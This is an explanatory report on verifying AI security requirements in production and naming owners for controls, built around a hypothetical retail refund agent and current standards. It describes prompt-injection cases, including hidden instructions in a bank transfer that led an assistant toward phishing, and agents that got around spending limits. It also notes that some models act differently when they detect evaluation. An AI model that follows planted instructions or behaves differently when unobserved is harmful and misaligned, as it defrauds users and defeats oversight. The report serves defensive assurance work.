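# Verifying AI security requirements in production and assigning ownership of security procedures

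## What does it mean to verify a security requirement and to own a procedure?

A security requirement is something that a system or organisation must do or be to resist attack. Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems take these requirements from laws, contracts, published standards and their own policies. They meet them through controls, which are technical or organisational measures, and procedures, which are steps that people must carry out, such as revoking a password or reporting an incident. Verifying a requirement means using evidence to establish whether the organisation meets it. Evidence is a record, reading or test result that another person can inspect and, where possible, reproduce. Owning a control or procedure means being named as responsible for it and having the authority to act on it. Verification and ownership matter most in production, the live environment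 where a system serves real users.

### The refund agent and the threats to it

A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The retailer pays an outside company, the model provider, to send text to its language model and receive text back. The retailer's own software supplies the rest: a system prompt (standing instructions that set the model's role and rules), read access to the order database, and a refund tool that sends money to a customer's card. The agent handles 100,000 conversations a day, far more than the staff could read.

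The retailer is imaginary, but systems like this one are in use and under attack. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026), Rein Security reported linked flaws in a major retailer's shopping assistant that could let attackers bypass its security controls.

Prompt injection is the threat most specific to such agents. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so that the model will follow them. For example, a customer could put them in an order's delivery note, which the agent will read later. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, demonstrated this attack at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent an account holder €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant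 for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Lynch (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk from NVIDIA's team of in-house attackers, concluded that builders should choose an agent's tools on the assumption that an attacker can control the model.

Data poisoning happens earlier. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines it as introducing malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. The retailer is exposed through the provider's training data, which it cannot see, and through its own data if it trains the model further on past conversations.

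An attacker with stolen credentials logs in as an employee or as the agent. A security officer quoted in Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) said such intrusions are harder to spot because security teams expect agents to work at odd hours. Model theft means copying a model, either from its files or by reconstructing it from many queries. It mainly threatens the provider, since the retailer never holds the files.

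### A state, a behaviour and a procedure

The requirement "The agent must be secure against prompt injection" combines different kinds of demands, and each kind needs different evidence.

Some requirements describe a state of the system, for example that only the agent's service account and four named supervisors may call the refund tool. An assessor can verify them by reading the configuration. Such requirements limit the damage even when the model misbehaves. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports on a month of simulated attacks against two workplace agents in production. The agents carried out actions with the broad permissions of a service account instead of the narrower permissions of the user who made the request. If the refund tool works that way, a customer who manipulates the agent can reach every order in the database. That customer can reach only their own orders if the tool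 rejects any order that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer.

Other requirements describe behaviour under attack. For example, instructions hidden in an order must trigger a refund in no more than one of every 1,000 attempts, for a stated set of attacks. Reading a configuration file can't verify this, so somebody has to attack the agent and count the successes. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts under stated conditions that achieve the attacker's goal. Results for models in general can't replace this test. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) described an experiment by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers in which nine out of ten leading models got around the spending limits that their users had set. This gives the retailer good reason to worry about its refund limits, but it doesn't provide a rate for the retailer's own agent,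 with its own prompt, tools and filters.

The remaining kind is a procedure. For example, when the agent starts issuing wrongful refunds, the engineer on duty must disable the refund tool within ten minutes of the alert, at any hour. The procedure can work at noon on Tuesday and fail on Sunday night even if the software hasn't changed, because it depends on who is awake, whether that person has the right access, and whether they believe they are allowed to use it.

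### Examine, interview and test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is preparing versions for AI systems, including single agents, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, sets out three methods for assessing the controls: examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies the same methods to private organisations that hold sensitive government information. Assessors review or analyse documents, settings, records and activities (examine), hold discussions with the people concerned (interview), and run a mechanism or activity under specified conditions to compare its actual and expected behaviour (test).

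The assessor applies these methods to small statements that are either true or false. For privileged accounts, which have special powers over a system, Ross and Pillitteri have the assessor determine whether the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold one, and then, separately, whether the system restricts the accounts to them. Checking these separately is useful for the refund tool, because if the retailer never wrote down who may call it, the assessor has nothing to compare the access list against.

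Applied to the three requirements on the refund agent, the methods yield quite different material:

| Requirement | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved accounts may call the refund tool | The live access list, set beside the approved one | Administrators, on how they grant and remove access | A call from an unapproved account, which the system should refuse |
| Hidden instructions trigger a refund in at most 1 of 1,000 attempts | Refund logs and the design of the filters | Developers, on which attacks they prepared for | Instructions planted in dummy orders, and a count of the refunds that follow |
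| The duty engineer disables the tool within ten minutes | The written plan, the rota and past incident records | The engineer, on the steps and the access they need | An unannounced drill, timed from the alert |

Examination takes little effort and is repeatable, and it may be nearly all the assessor needs to verify a state. It is weak evidence for a procedure, because the duty engineer may never have opened even a well-written plan. A five-minute conversation with that engineer can reveal this, but it only shows what the engineer says they would do. Tests come closest to showing what actually happens, but they cover only the conditions the tester chose. Ross and Pillitteri therefore give every method two further attributes, depth (how rigorous it is) and coverage (how much the assessor looks at). With 100,000 conversations a day, a finding from the refund logs is hard to interpret until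 the reader knows whether the assessor went through fifty of them or all of them.

According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the purpose of all this work is to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A prompt injection filter can meet the first two conditions but fail the third if it is installed properly and runs on every message, but attackers still get past it.

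Each assessment ends in a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri also allow the second finding when the assessor could not obtain enough information to decide. If the retailer rents a model and the provider will not disclose how it screens training data for poisoning, the retailer's assessor cannot record "satisfied" just because nobody found a problem.

Testing a live system carries its own risks. NIST warned in a superseded edition of SP 800-53A that an assessment can take a critical component offline or cause it to fail. A successful test attack on the refund agent pays out real money unless the testers use dummy orders and cards.

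### Before release and in production

If the retailer ran every test in the table before launch and passed them all, it would have evidence only about the agent as it stood on launch day, under test conditions. Pillitteri's summary of the current SP 800-53A therefore places assessments at various phases of a system's life, and ETSI requires testing before deployment and recommends monitoring behaviour afterwards.

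Even on launch day, test conditions do not fully match real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025. It reports that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. AI systems can also respond differently to the same input at different times, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently when they are not.

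The system's data, tools and prompts keep changing after launch. Every new order contains text that no tester has seen. If the retailer adds a way to redirect parcels, a hidden instruction that was harmless last week could now lead to a stolen parcel. Prompts sometimes change without permission. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes three occasions in 2025 when an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the other.

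The rented model can change without the retailer doing anything. Chauvin and colleagues measured how often this may happen. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where providers serve models) at ten providers, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the leading probabilities. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model, so the researchers averaged them over 24 readings and compared each average with the average of the neighbouring 24. They flagged a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent mean.

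The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm these changes because they had no list of true changes to compare with. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether an agent built on the endpoint became easier to attack. Most endpoints showed no change during the observation period. These findings give the retailer a reason to repeat its tests, but they don't prove that any particular result is out of date.

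In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite a confirmed case of a model degrading with no change to the interface that customers used. In a 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three faults that degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. The researchers' own trial of 25 prompts provides weaker evidence. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a check for safe encoding the next day. They suspected a silent update, but chance could also explain the failure, since some of their prompts passed on one run and failed on another.

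The proposal is sounder than the trial. The deploying organisation writes down its own thresholds, groups its tests by risk, and adopts an update only if the new version passes in every group. A provider's general benchmark scores cannot replace these tests, because an update can improve the average and still break the one behaviour the retailer depends on. However, this process only blocks updates that the retailer can see and refuse. For unannounced changes, the retailer can only rerun the tests on a schedule and have a fallback ready.

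*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, supplies a simple measure for such reruns:

$$D = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stored test requests that the retailer runs on both the old and new versions of the system, and $k$ is the number for which the two versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal, a handover to staff or a refund. $D$ estimates the probability that the update changes the type of outcome for a request. If 12 of 1,000 stored requests end differently after an update, $D$ is 0.012, and a person should look at those 12, some of which may be improvements. $D$ does not detect changes within a type, so a refund of €400 where the old version paid €40 counts as no change, and the retailer has to check amounts separately.

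### Who answers for the result

Checks that run every day produce findings that somebody has to act on. Practitioners at the workshops that Rao and colleagues analysed treated how that would happen as unsettled. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. These remarks cannot show how common the problem is, but they came from people whose work involves AI monitoring.

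An owner is the one named person who is accountable for a control or procedure and has the authority to act on it. A department or shared mailbox cannot be an owner, because each person who receives a message can reasonably assume a colleague has dealt with it. A manager who would be blamed for wrongful refunds but cannot order the refund tool turned off is not an owner either.

Owning a procedure means being accountable for it, which is different from carrying it out. At the retailer, the duty engineer disables the tool, but the head of customer operations owns the procedure. The owner must ensure that a trained engineer is on duty every night, that the engineer's access works, and that nobody hesitates to disable the tool because of lost sales. If the engineer falls ill, a substitute takes over the task and the head of customer operations remains accountable. The earlier edition of NIST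 SP 800-53A divided security assessments similarly, giving system owners primary responsibility while developers, auditors and security staff typically carried them out. Many organisations record this division in a responsibility matrix.

Nobody at the retailer can repair the provider's model, but an owner there can answer for the decision to keep using it, and can switch the agent to another model or take it out of service. ETSI divides duties among groups such as developers, who create or adapt models and systems, and system operators, who deploy them. One company can belong to both groups. This division identifies which organisation has a duty, but not which person within it.

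Suppose the retailer compares the refund tool's access list with the approved list every night. One night the check fails because a contractor's test account, left over from a finished trial, can still issue refunds. The software sends an alert to the address of a project team that no longer exists. The check fails every night for about three weeks, until someone steals the contractor's password and uses the account. The requirement was verifiable and the check worked every time, but no one with the authority to remove the account heard about the failures. If the retailer had instead named an owner and told them only to keep refunds secure, that person would have had no list to compare and no failure to act on.

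## What do current AI security standards ask for, and how much of it can be checked?

Standards bodies and industry groups publish lists of security requirements for AI systems, so the retailer doesn't have to write its own from scratch. It can tell customers and business partners that it follows one of these lists, but the value of that claim depends on how many of the requirements someone outside the company could check.

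### The main standards and their status

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted its baseline standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard has 72 numbered provisions grouped under 13 principles, which cover a system from its design to the disposal of its data and models. For example, provision 5.2.2-5, under Principle 6, requires organisations to have plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. The retailer falls under the provisions for system operators because it deploys the agent, and under those for developers because it built the software around the rented model.

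ETSI put its guidance on assessing conformity into a companion document, TS 104 216. A notice on Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, described the companion as still in development in January 2026. EN 304 223 lists it among documents that may be useful but are "not required for conformance", so a company could claim to meet the standard without using the companion's methods, even once ETSI finishes it. Also in January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a separate method for automated, continuing assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining.

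OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, released version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* in 2026. The standard contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, Level 2 to production systems such as those that serve customers or process personal data, and Level 3 to critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. The refund agent belongs at Level 2 at least. Beard notes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a commentary from the assurance firm LRQA, that the chapter on agents covers limits on what an agent may consume, human approval of high-impact actions, and an emergency stop. The standard deliberately leaves out governance and risk assessment. OWASP also provides a wiki with audit steps and evidence to collect for every requirement.

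The longest of these lists comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a spreadsheet of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with a questionnaire of 320 questions. A company can assess itself and submit the result to the Alliance's registry, or seek certification through a third-party audit. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) addresses companies like the retailer, which build applications on top of models.

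Bregkou also reports how much the matrix overlaps with other texts. The EU AI Act fully covers 50 of the 247 controls, partly covers 112 and does not cover 85. These counts compare subject matter, so two texts that both ask for "appropriate" protection could match perfectly without giving an assessor anything to measure.

The US overlays are much less advanced. An overlay is a selection of controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, adapted to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* got its present name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans five overlays, and the one for single agents would suit the refund agent. When the name changed, NIST listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The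 outline covers predictive AI, which does not include the retailer's agent. The retailer can use the existing catalogue, but no AI overlay is finished.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have also drafted *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), known as prEN 18282, to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. That article requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft for comment in May 2026 and warned that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard yet. DIN, the German standards body, took comments until 15 July, and the standards distributor iTeh lists CEN's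 draft as not harmonised. A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, which reserves that category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the draft also lets companies apply it to other systems.

### What "shall" and "should" change

Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements that anyone claiming conformity has to meet, and "should" for recommendations that a company can depart from and still conform. In EN 304 223, 49 of the 72 provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only "should".

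Under its monitoring principle, the standard requires system operators to log system and user actions (5.4.2-1), but only recommends that they analyse those logs (5.4.2-2) and watch for changes in behaviour that could affect security (5.4.2-4). The retailer could store the logs of all 100,000 daily conversations, never open them, and still meet every binding provision under that principle.

Some of ETSI's recommendations are easier to check than some of its binding provisions. For example, ETSI recommends that developers record the source of their training data, such as a web address, and the date and time they obtained it (5.2.4-2.1). An assessor can check these records entry by entry. ETSI requires systems to withstand attacks (5.1.2-2) but gives assessors no measure of success.

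### Sorting provisions by the evidence they need

The table sorts 17 provisions by the evidence that would settle whether an organisation meets them. "EN" stands for EN 304 223 and "AICM" for the AI Controls Matrix. The selection illustrates how provisions differ, so the number of rows in a class does not reflect how common that class is.

**Classification of provisions (this report's own analysis; wording shortened)**

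| Class | Provision | What it asks for | Why it falls here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable from the system | EN 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers shall release cryptographic hashes of model components they make available | Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and compare |
| | EN 5.2.2-3 | Developers shall keep non-public training data only in training and development environments | A search of production storage can find data that should not be there |
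| | EN 5.4.2-1 | System operators shall log system and user actions | The assessor performs an action and looks for the entry |
| | EN 5.2.4-3 | Developers should log changes to system prompts | Comparing the running prompt with the last logged version exposes an unlogged change |
| | AISVS C9.4.3 | Agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule | Issue dates show the interval, once the organisation has set one |
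| Measurable by attack tests | EN 5.2.2-2 | Developers that offer outsiders an interface to a model shall apply controls that mitigate attacks through it | Testers can run the same attack with and without the controls |
| | EN 5.2.1-4 | Organisations shall protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | Testers try to reach the data from accounts without permission |
| | EN 5.2.5-4 | Developers should check that outputs do not let users reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data | Testers attempt it and measure what they recover |
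| | EN 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers should check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system | Testers try to steer the system and count successes |
| Shown only by records | EN 5.2.2-5 | Developers and system operators shall create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | The system's settings hold no trace of a past drill |
| | EN 5.2.5-2 | System operators shall test the system before deployment | After launch, only dated results show that the test came first |
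| | EN 5.2.3-2 | System operators shall justify in documents their use of poorly documented or poorly secured models | The document is itself what the provision demands |
| | EN 5.2.3-4 | System operators shall tell end-users before they update models | The dates of the notice and the update show the order |
| | AICM A&A-01 | Organisations maintain audit policies and review them at least annually | Approvals and version histories show the reviews |
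| Not verifiable as written | EN 5.1.2-2 | Developers and system operators shall ensure that systems withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | No set of attacks, number of attempts or tolerable rate |
| | EN 5.1.3-1.3 | System operators shall apply controls in view of cost and their risk tolerance | The company's own tolerance decides what is enough |
| | EN 5.2.1-4.2 | Developers shall give confidential training data and model weights proportionate protection | No scale for "proportionate" |

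A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A company can use it to confirm that it received the model the developer released, but not that the model wasn't trained on poisoned data. The retailer can't use a hash at all, because its provider never gives it the model file. So a provision can be easy to check but irrelevant to a particular system.

Some provisions need more than one kind of evidence. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its functions require, and also calls for an assessment of the risks. The retailer's assessor can see in the settings that the agent may issue refunds and change delivery addresses, but needs a written list of the agent's functions to decide whether it needs permission to change addresses. For the risk assessment, the evidence is a document.

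For the provisions in the attack-test class, ETSI names what an attacker might be after, such as training data or influence over the system, so testers know roughly what counts as a successful attack. ETSI's example for provision 5.2.2-2 is a limit on how often a customer can query a model, which makes reverse engineering harder. A tester can run the same copying attack with the limit on and off and compare how long it takes. But the provision contains no pass mark, so a limit that stretches the attack from two days to three counts as mitigation, even though the extra day may not deter an attacker.

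The two provisions on outputs come closest to calling for an attack success rate for an agent like the retailer's, but both are only recommendations. The binding duty to resist attack is in provision 5.1.2-2, and no test can settle whether a system meets it. A company can therefore skip the measurements and declare that its system withstands attacks, and an assessor would have no grounds to contradict it.

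Records often show that somebody did something but not that it went well. Suppose the retailer plants hidden instructions in 1,000 dummy orders before launch, sees 400 of them trigger refunds, and launches anyway. If the provider supported the test, the retailer has met provision 5.2.5-2, which requires a test but no particular result. Similarly, an assessor can run a new drill to see whether the incident plan works today, but only a dated record shows that the retailer tested it earlier, as provision 5.2.2-5 requires.

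The AI Controls Matrix also contains such provisions. Control A&A-01 asks organisations to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" their audit policies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct auditors to confirm that the policies are under version control, that leadership has formally signed them, and that someone is responsible for maintaining them. These checks provide good evidence that the policies are documented and approved, but weak evidence that they are applied, because that depends on what staff do after the policies are signed.

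"Withstand" in provision 5.1.2-2 can be read strictly or loosely, and neither reading gives a usable test. On the strict reading, a single successful attack violates the provision. ETSI is very unlikely to intend this, because it warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even with controls in place. On the loose reading, some successful attacks are tolerable, but the standard sets no maximum rate. If hidden instructions trigger refunds in 3 of 1,000 attempts, two assessors could both read the text correctly and still disagree on whether the system passes.

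Provision 5.1.3-1.3 fails for another reason. ETSI does not require a written limit on acceptable losses, so management can decide what it will tolerate after it has seen the losses. Suppose the retailer decides against a filter because it would cost €200,000 a year. The decision conforms if management accepts the remaining risk. An assessor could challenge it if the retailer had set a written limit of €50,000 a year in fraudulent refunds and was losing twice that.

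### "Verify that" and the missing schedule

Every AISVS requirement begins with "Verify that". *序文*, the preface to an earlier draft, explains that this wording emphasises testability and that the standard excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance". But the wording does little to guarantee that a requirement can be tested. For example, C9.4.3, which OWASP uses to explain its numbering, reads in version 1.0: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule."

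These credentials are the keys or tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. Rotating them means replacing them so that the old ones stop working. OWASP does not set the schedule, so a retailer can meet C9.4.3 by replacing its agent's key every day, or by writing down a ten-year interval and keeping to it.

The protection from key rotation depends mostly on the time between replacements. A thief who copies a key unnoticed can use it until the next replacement. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in an interval of length $T$, the thief can use the key for $T/2$ on average. That is 12 hours with daily rotation, six months with yearly rotation and five years with the ten-year schedule.

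An assessor who follows Ross and Pillitteri checks first whether the retailer has a schedule, and then whether the issue dates of the agent's keys follow it. Both checks have a yes or no answer, but neither tests whether the schedule's intervals are short enough. Two companies that pass could have intervals that differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

C9.4.3 is still much easier to make testable than ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 on withstanding attacks. The retailer only has to specify a number of days for C9.4.3. For provision 5.1.2-2, it would have to choose the attacks, the attacker's knowledge of the system, the number of attempts and the tolerable rate, which would mean writing most of the requirement itself.

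An earlier draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, required credentials to be rotated both on a schedule and at signs of compromise, with rapid revocation if the organisation suspected an attack. C9.4.3 as released covers only scheduled rotation. The numbering also changed, because rotation was C9.4.4 in that draft and C9.4.3 covered audit logs that reveal tampering. An auditor could therefore check the wrong control if a contract cites "C9.4.3" without a version, so OWASP recommends the form v1.0-C9.4.3.

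The draft also shows that requirements opening with the same two words can differ in how easily they can be checked. One requirement was that a human approval of a high-impact action work only once. The retailer could test this by approving a dummy refund, sending the same approval again and seeing whether a second payment goes out. Another was that checks after an action detect unintended side effects. An assessor couldn't tell whether a system meets that requirement without knowing which side effects count and what share of them the checks have to catch. Beard's claim that AI security "is becoming measurable" holds for the approval requirement but not yet for the one on side effects.

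### Why standards leave values open

AISVS applies to both internal tools and critical infrastructure, and no single rotation interval suits both. An agent that exists for five minutes can receive a new key for each task. A machine at a remote site may be offline for weeks, so daily rotation could lock it out of the systems it needs. If OWASP had written "every 30 days" into C9.4.3, the interval would have been far too long for the agent and possibly too short for the machine.

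CEN and CENELEC's draft notes that AI security techniques cannot be equally mature or available for every type of system. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use another measure if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* for companies that run the layer connecting models to other software. The guidelines ask auditors to apply professional judgement because technology and regulation change quickly.

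A fixed limit on the attack success rate would go out of date faster than most numerical limits, because attackers keep finding new attacks. The retailer could keep meeting a limit of 1 in 1,000 for years after criminals had stopped using the attacks that the limit was based on.

The European draft may also have this problem. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate, and they devote a clause to testing, with subclauses on poisoning, adversarial attacks and what testers should assume the attacker knows. But the subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. That is hardly enough space to set a threshold for every attack on every type of high-risk system, so providers will probably have to set many of the thresholds themselves.

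When a standard lets a company set its own pass mark, the company can save money and trouble by setting a lenient one. Requiring it to justify the choice in writing limits this, because outsiders can then read and dispute the reasons. ETSI requires such a justification from system operators that use poorly documented models (5.2.3-2), but not from those that choose their controls by cost and risk tolerance (5.1.3-1.3). C9.4.3 requires the retailer to have a schedule, but not to explain why it chose ten years.

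## Which requirements can be read directly from a running system?

Once the retailer has set its own pass marks, it can check some of them without attacking the agent or interviewing anyone. The list of accounts that may issue refunds, the age of a key and the text of the system prompt are all data in the running system, so software can read them as often as the retailer wants. Security teams call this continuous checking, although the checks usually run at short, fixed intervals.

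### From inventory to alert

A check on tool permissions starts from an inventory of everything the check has to cover. The retailer runs agents besides the refund agent, for example to reorder stock and write product descriptions. The inventory names each agent, its service account and its owner.

For each agent on the list, a script queries the access-control service for the tools the agent's account can currently use. It has to query the service that enforces the permissions, because a design document describes only the intended permissions. The script then compares the result with the approved list of tools. The retailer should keep that list where no administrator of the agent can change it alone. Otherwise one administrator could both add a permission and approve it, and the check would pass.

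The script records the permissions it found and the version of the approved list it used, so that another person can repeat the comparison. It also records the time, because a pass is evidence only about the moment of the check. If the two lists differ, the script alerts the agent's owner, who either removes any unapproved permission or gets it approved.

The interval between checks limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. If the refund agent has a permission it should not have, it could handle up to 700,000 conversations before a weekly check detects the fault, compared with about 4,200 for an hourly check.

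### FedRAMP 20x

The US government has built a certification programme around checks of this kind. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services for use by federal agencies. Its traditional route, Rev5, relies on yearly assessments and a written security plan. Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, puts the typical plan at 800 to 1,000 pages or more. In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a new route, 20x, to replace much of that writing with evidence from the live service. It covers cloud services whether or not they use AI. The retailer needs a certificate only if it sells to US agencies, but it can use the same method.

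The core of 20x is a set of Key Security Indicators, short statements of a security outcome. The first draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators*, dates from April 2025. FedRAMP hoped that providers could often derive true-or-false answers automatically from technical configurations. The current list, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), has 46 entries, down from 60 before a revision in May 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026). FedRAMP turned ten indicators into ordinary rules, merged four on training into one, and folded one on phishing-resistant logins into another. More than 150 other rules also apply to providers, so meeting the indicators is only part of the work.

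None of the 46 indicators mentions AI models, prompts or agents, but several fit the refund agent. One calls for each user or device to have access only to the resources it needs. Another calls for automated, regular rotation of keys and other secrets but, like the rotation requirement in OWASP's standard, doesn't specify the number of days between rotations.

FedRAMP left such numbers out on purpose. Its *Key Security Indicators*, the guidance that introduces the list, states that the programme does not mandate specific numbers or implementations in most cases. FedRAMP expects providers to publish their own measurements and compete on them. An agency can then prefer a provider that replaces keys weekly to one that does so yearly, but only if someone at the agency reads the figures and knows which interval is better.

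FedRAMP specifies how often providers have to check their resources. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026, published on 24 June, combine the pilot requirements and the older ones into a single rulebook with four certification classes, from A (the least demanding) to D. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) distinguishes machine-based resources, such as servers, accounts and settings, from those that are not machine-based, such as a written incident procedure. Under 20x, Class B providers must check machine-based resources at least every seven days and Class C providers at least every three days, while Class A providers should check them monthly. Other resources need a check every three months. These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

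During the pilots, FedRAMP called this repeated checking "persistent validation". The pilot rules, *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required providers to treat a failure in the checking process as a vulnerability, just like a fault in the service. The 2026 rules keep this requirement and extend it to documentation, so providers must also find out-of-date descriptions of controls and fix them as vulnerabilities.

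The rules also set target times for reducing the risk from a vulnerability after the provider has evaluated it. For the most harmful vulnerabilities that attackers can probably exploit and can reach from the internet, FedRAMP recommends four days in Class B, two days in Class C and 12 hours in Class D.

Class C providers must also keep daily data for each indicator for up to a year, including whether the checks passed. This history lets a reader distinguish a service that passed all year from one that failed for eleven months and passed in the week of the audit. Class B providers originally had to keep historical metrics too, but an October change in FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) made this a recommendation for them.

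FedRAMP uses "verification" for evidence that a measure is in place and "validation" for evidence that the measure works, which are easy to confuse in a single check. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives the example of a firewall, where the provider verifies that the rules to block traffic exist and then validates that the firewall blocks the traffic. For the refund agent, verification would be reading the firewall's settings, and validation would be trying to connect from the agent's server to a forbidden address and watching the attempt fail.

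### What the pilots showed

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 providers sent complete submissions, twice as many as the programme managed to review during the pilot. The submissions ranged from excellent to very confusing. FedRAMP concluded that indicators could show the state of a service in near real time and replace static yearly assessments.

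The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, tried the method at a higher security level. It was open to providers that had passed the first pilot, AI services that FedRAMP had prioritised, and a few other types of service. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorised the first group, limited to three participants, on 6 March, and six more providers by 27 April. Reviews went much faster when a provider had clearly defined what would make each check fail, and when an independent assessor had read the code behind the checks.

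Participants in the second pilot had to automate the validation of at least 70% of the indicators, according to *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS counted 63 indicators at the time, so participants had to automate at least 45. The guide sorts the indicators by the evidence they need. Software alone can validate limits on network traffic, for instance, while reports written after an incident need human work. Vulnerability management needs both software and people, because scanners find the flaws but people have to write down how quickly the company will fix them.

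The 70% is a share of indicators, not of risk. A provider could automate every check on encryption and networks but review its incident procedures only at a yearly meeting, although a slow response might harm it more than a wrong network setting. Under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP has providers verify, for each indicator, that their automation is accurate and sufficient or that a measure doesn't need automation. Full automation still seems rare. Schellman, a FedRAMP assessment firm, reports that most providers are "partially automated", so its assessors have to explain in writing where the automation stops.

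Teuscher led several submissions in the first pilot and describes the work firsthand. The indicators then had 51 parts to validate, and FedRAMP aimed to automate more than 80% of requirements. One or two full-time engineers prepared a submission using AI tools and material from earlier audits. They collected most of the evidence through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another, and showed it on live dashboards. Teuscher reports saving time and money, but the paper contains no measured comparison with the older route. A team that already had good engineering habits and recent audits also started with an advantage.

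The pilots are good evidence that companies can build such checks and that a government office can review them. They are much weaker evidence about security, because FedRAMP's two recaps give the number of submissions and authorisations but not the number of faults the checks caught or missed.

### Seven checks for the refund agent

The retailer can apply the same method to its agent. The thresholds and intervals below are examples for an agent that pays out money. They do not come from FedRAMP or another standard.

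| Check | Data source | Query | Threshold | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version label in the provider's replies, or the model file if the retailer hosts the model itself | List labels that differ from the approved one, or recompute the file's hash and compare | No differences | Hourly |
| System prompt | Requests on their way from the agent's software to the provider | Hash the fixed part of each prompt and compare it with the hash of the approved version | No differences | Every five minutes |
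| Tool permissions | The access-control service | List tools and refund limits that go beyond the approved list | No extra permissions | Hourly and after every release |
| Credential age | The key-management system and the retailer's account with the provider | List active keys by date of issue | No key older than 30 days | Daily |
| Actions logged | The payment company's record of refunds and the agent's log | Find refunds without a matching log entry | 100% matched within 24 hours | Daily |
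| Outbound destinations | The network gateway's log | List addresses that the agent's servers reached and the retailer has not approved | None | Hourly |
| Unregistered AI services | Network logs, cloud bills and expense claims | List AI services in use that are missing from the inventory | None missing for more than seven days | Weekly |

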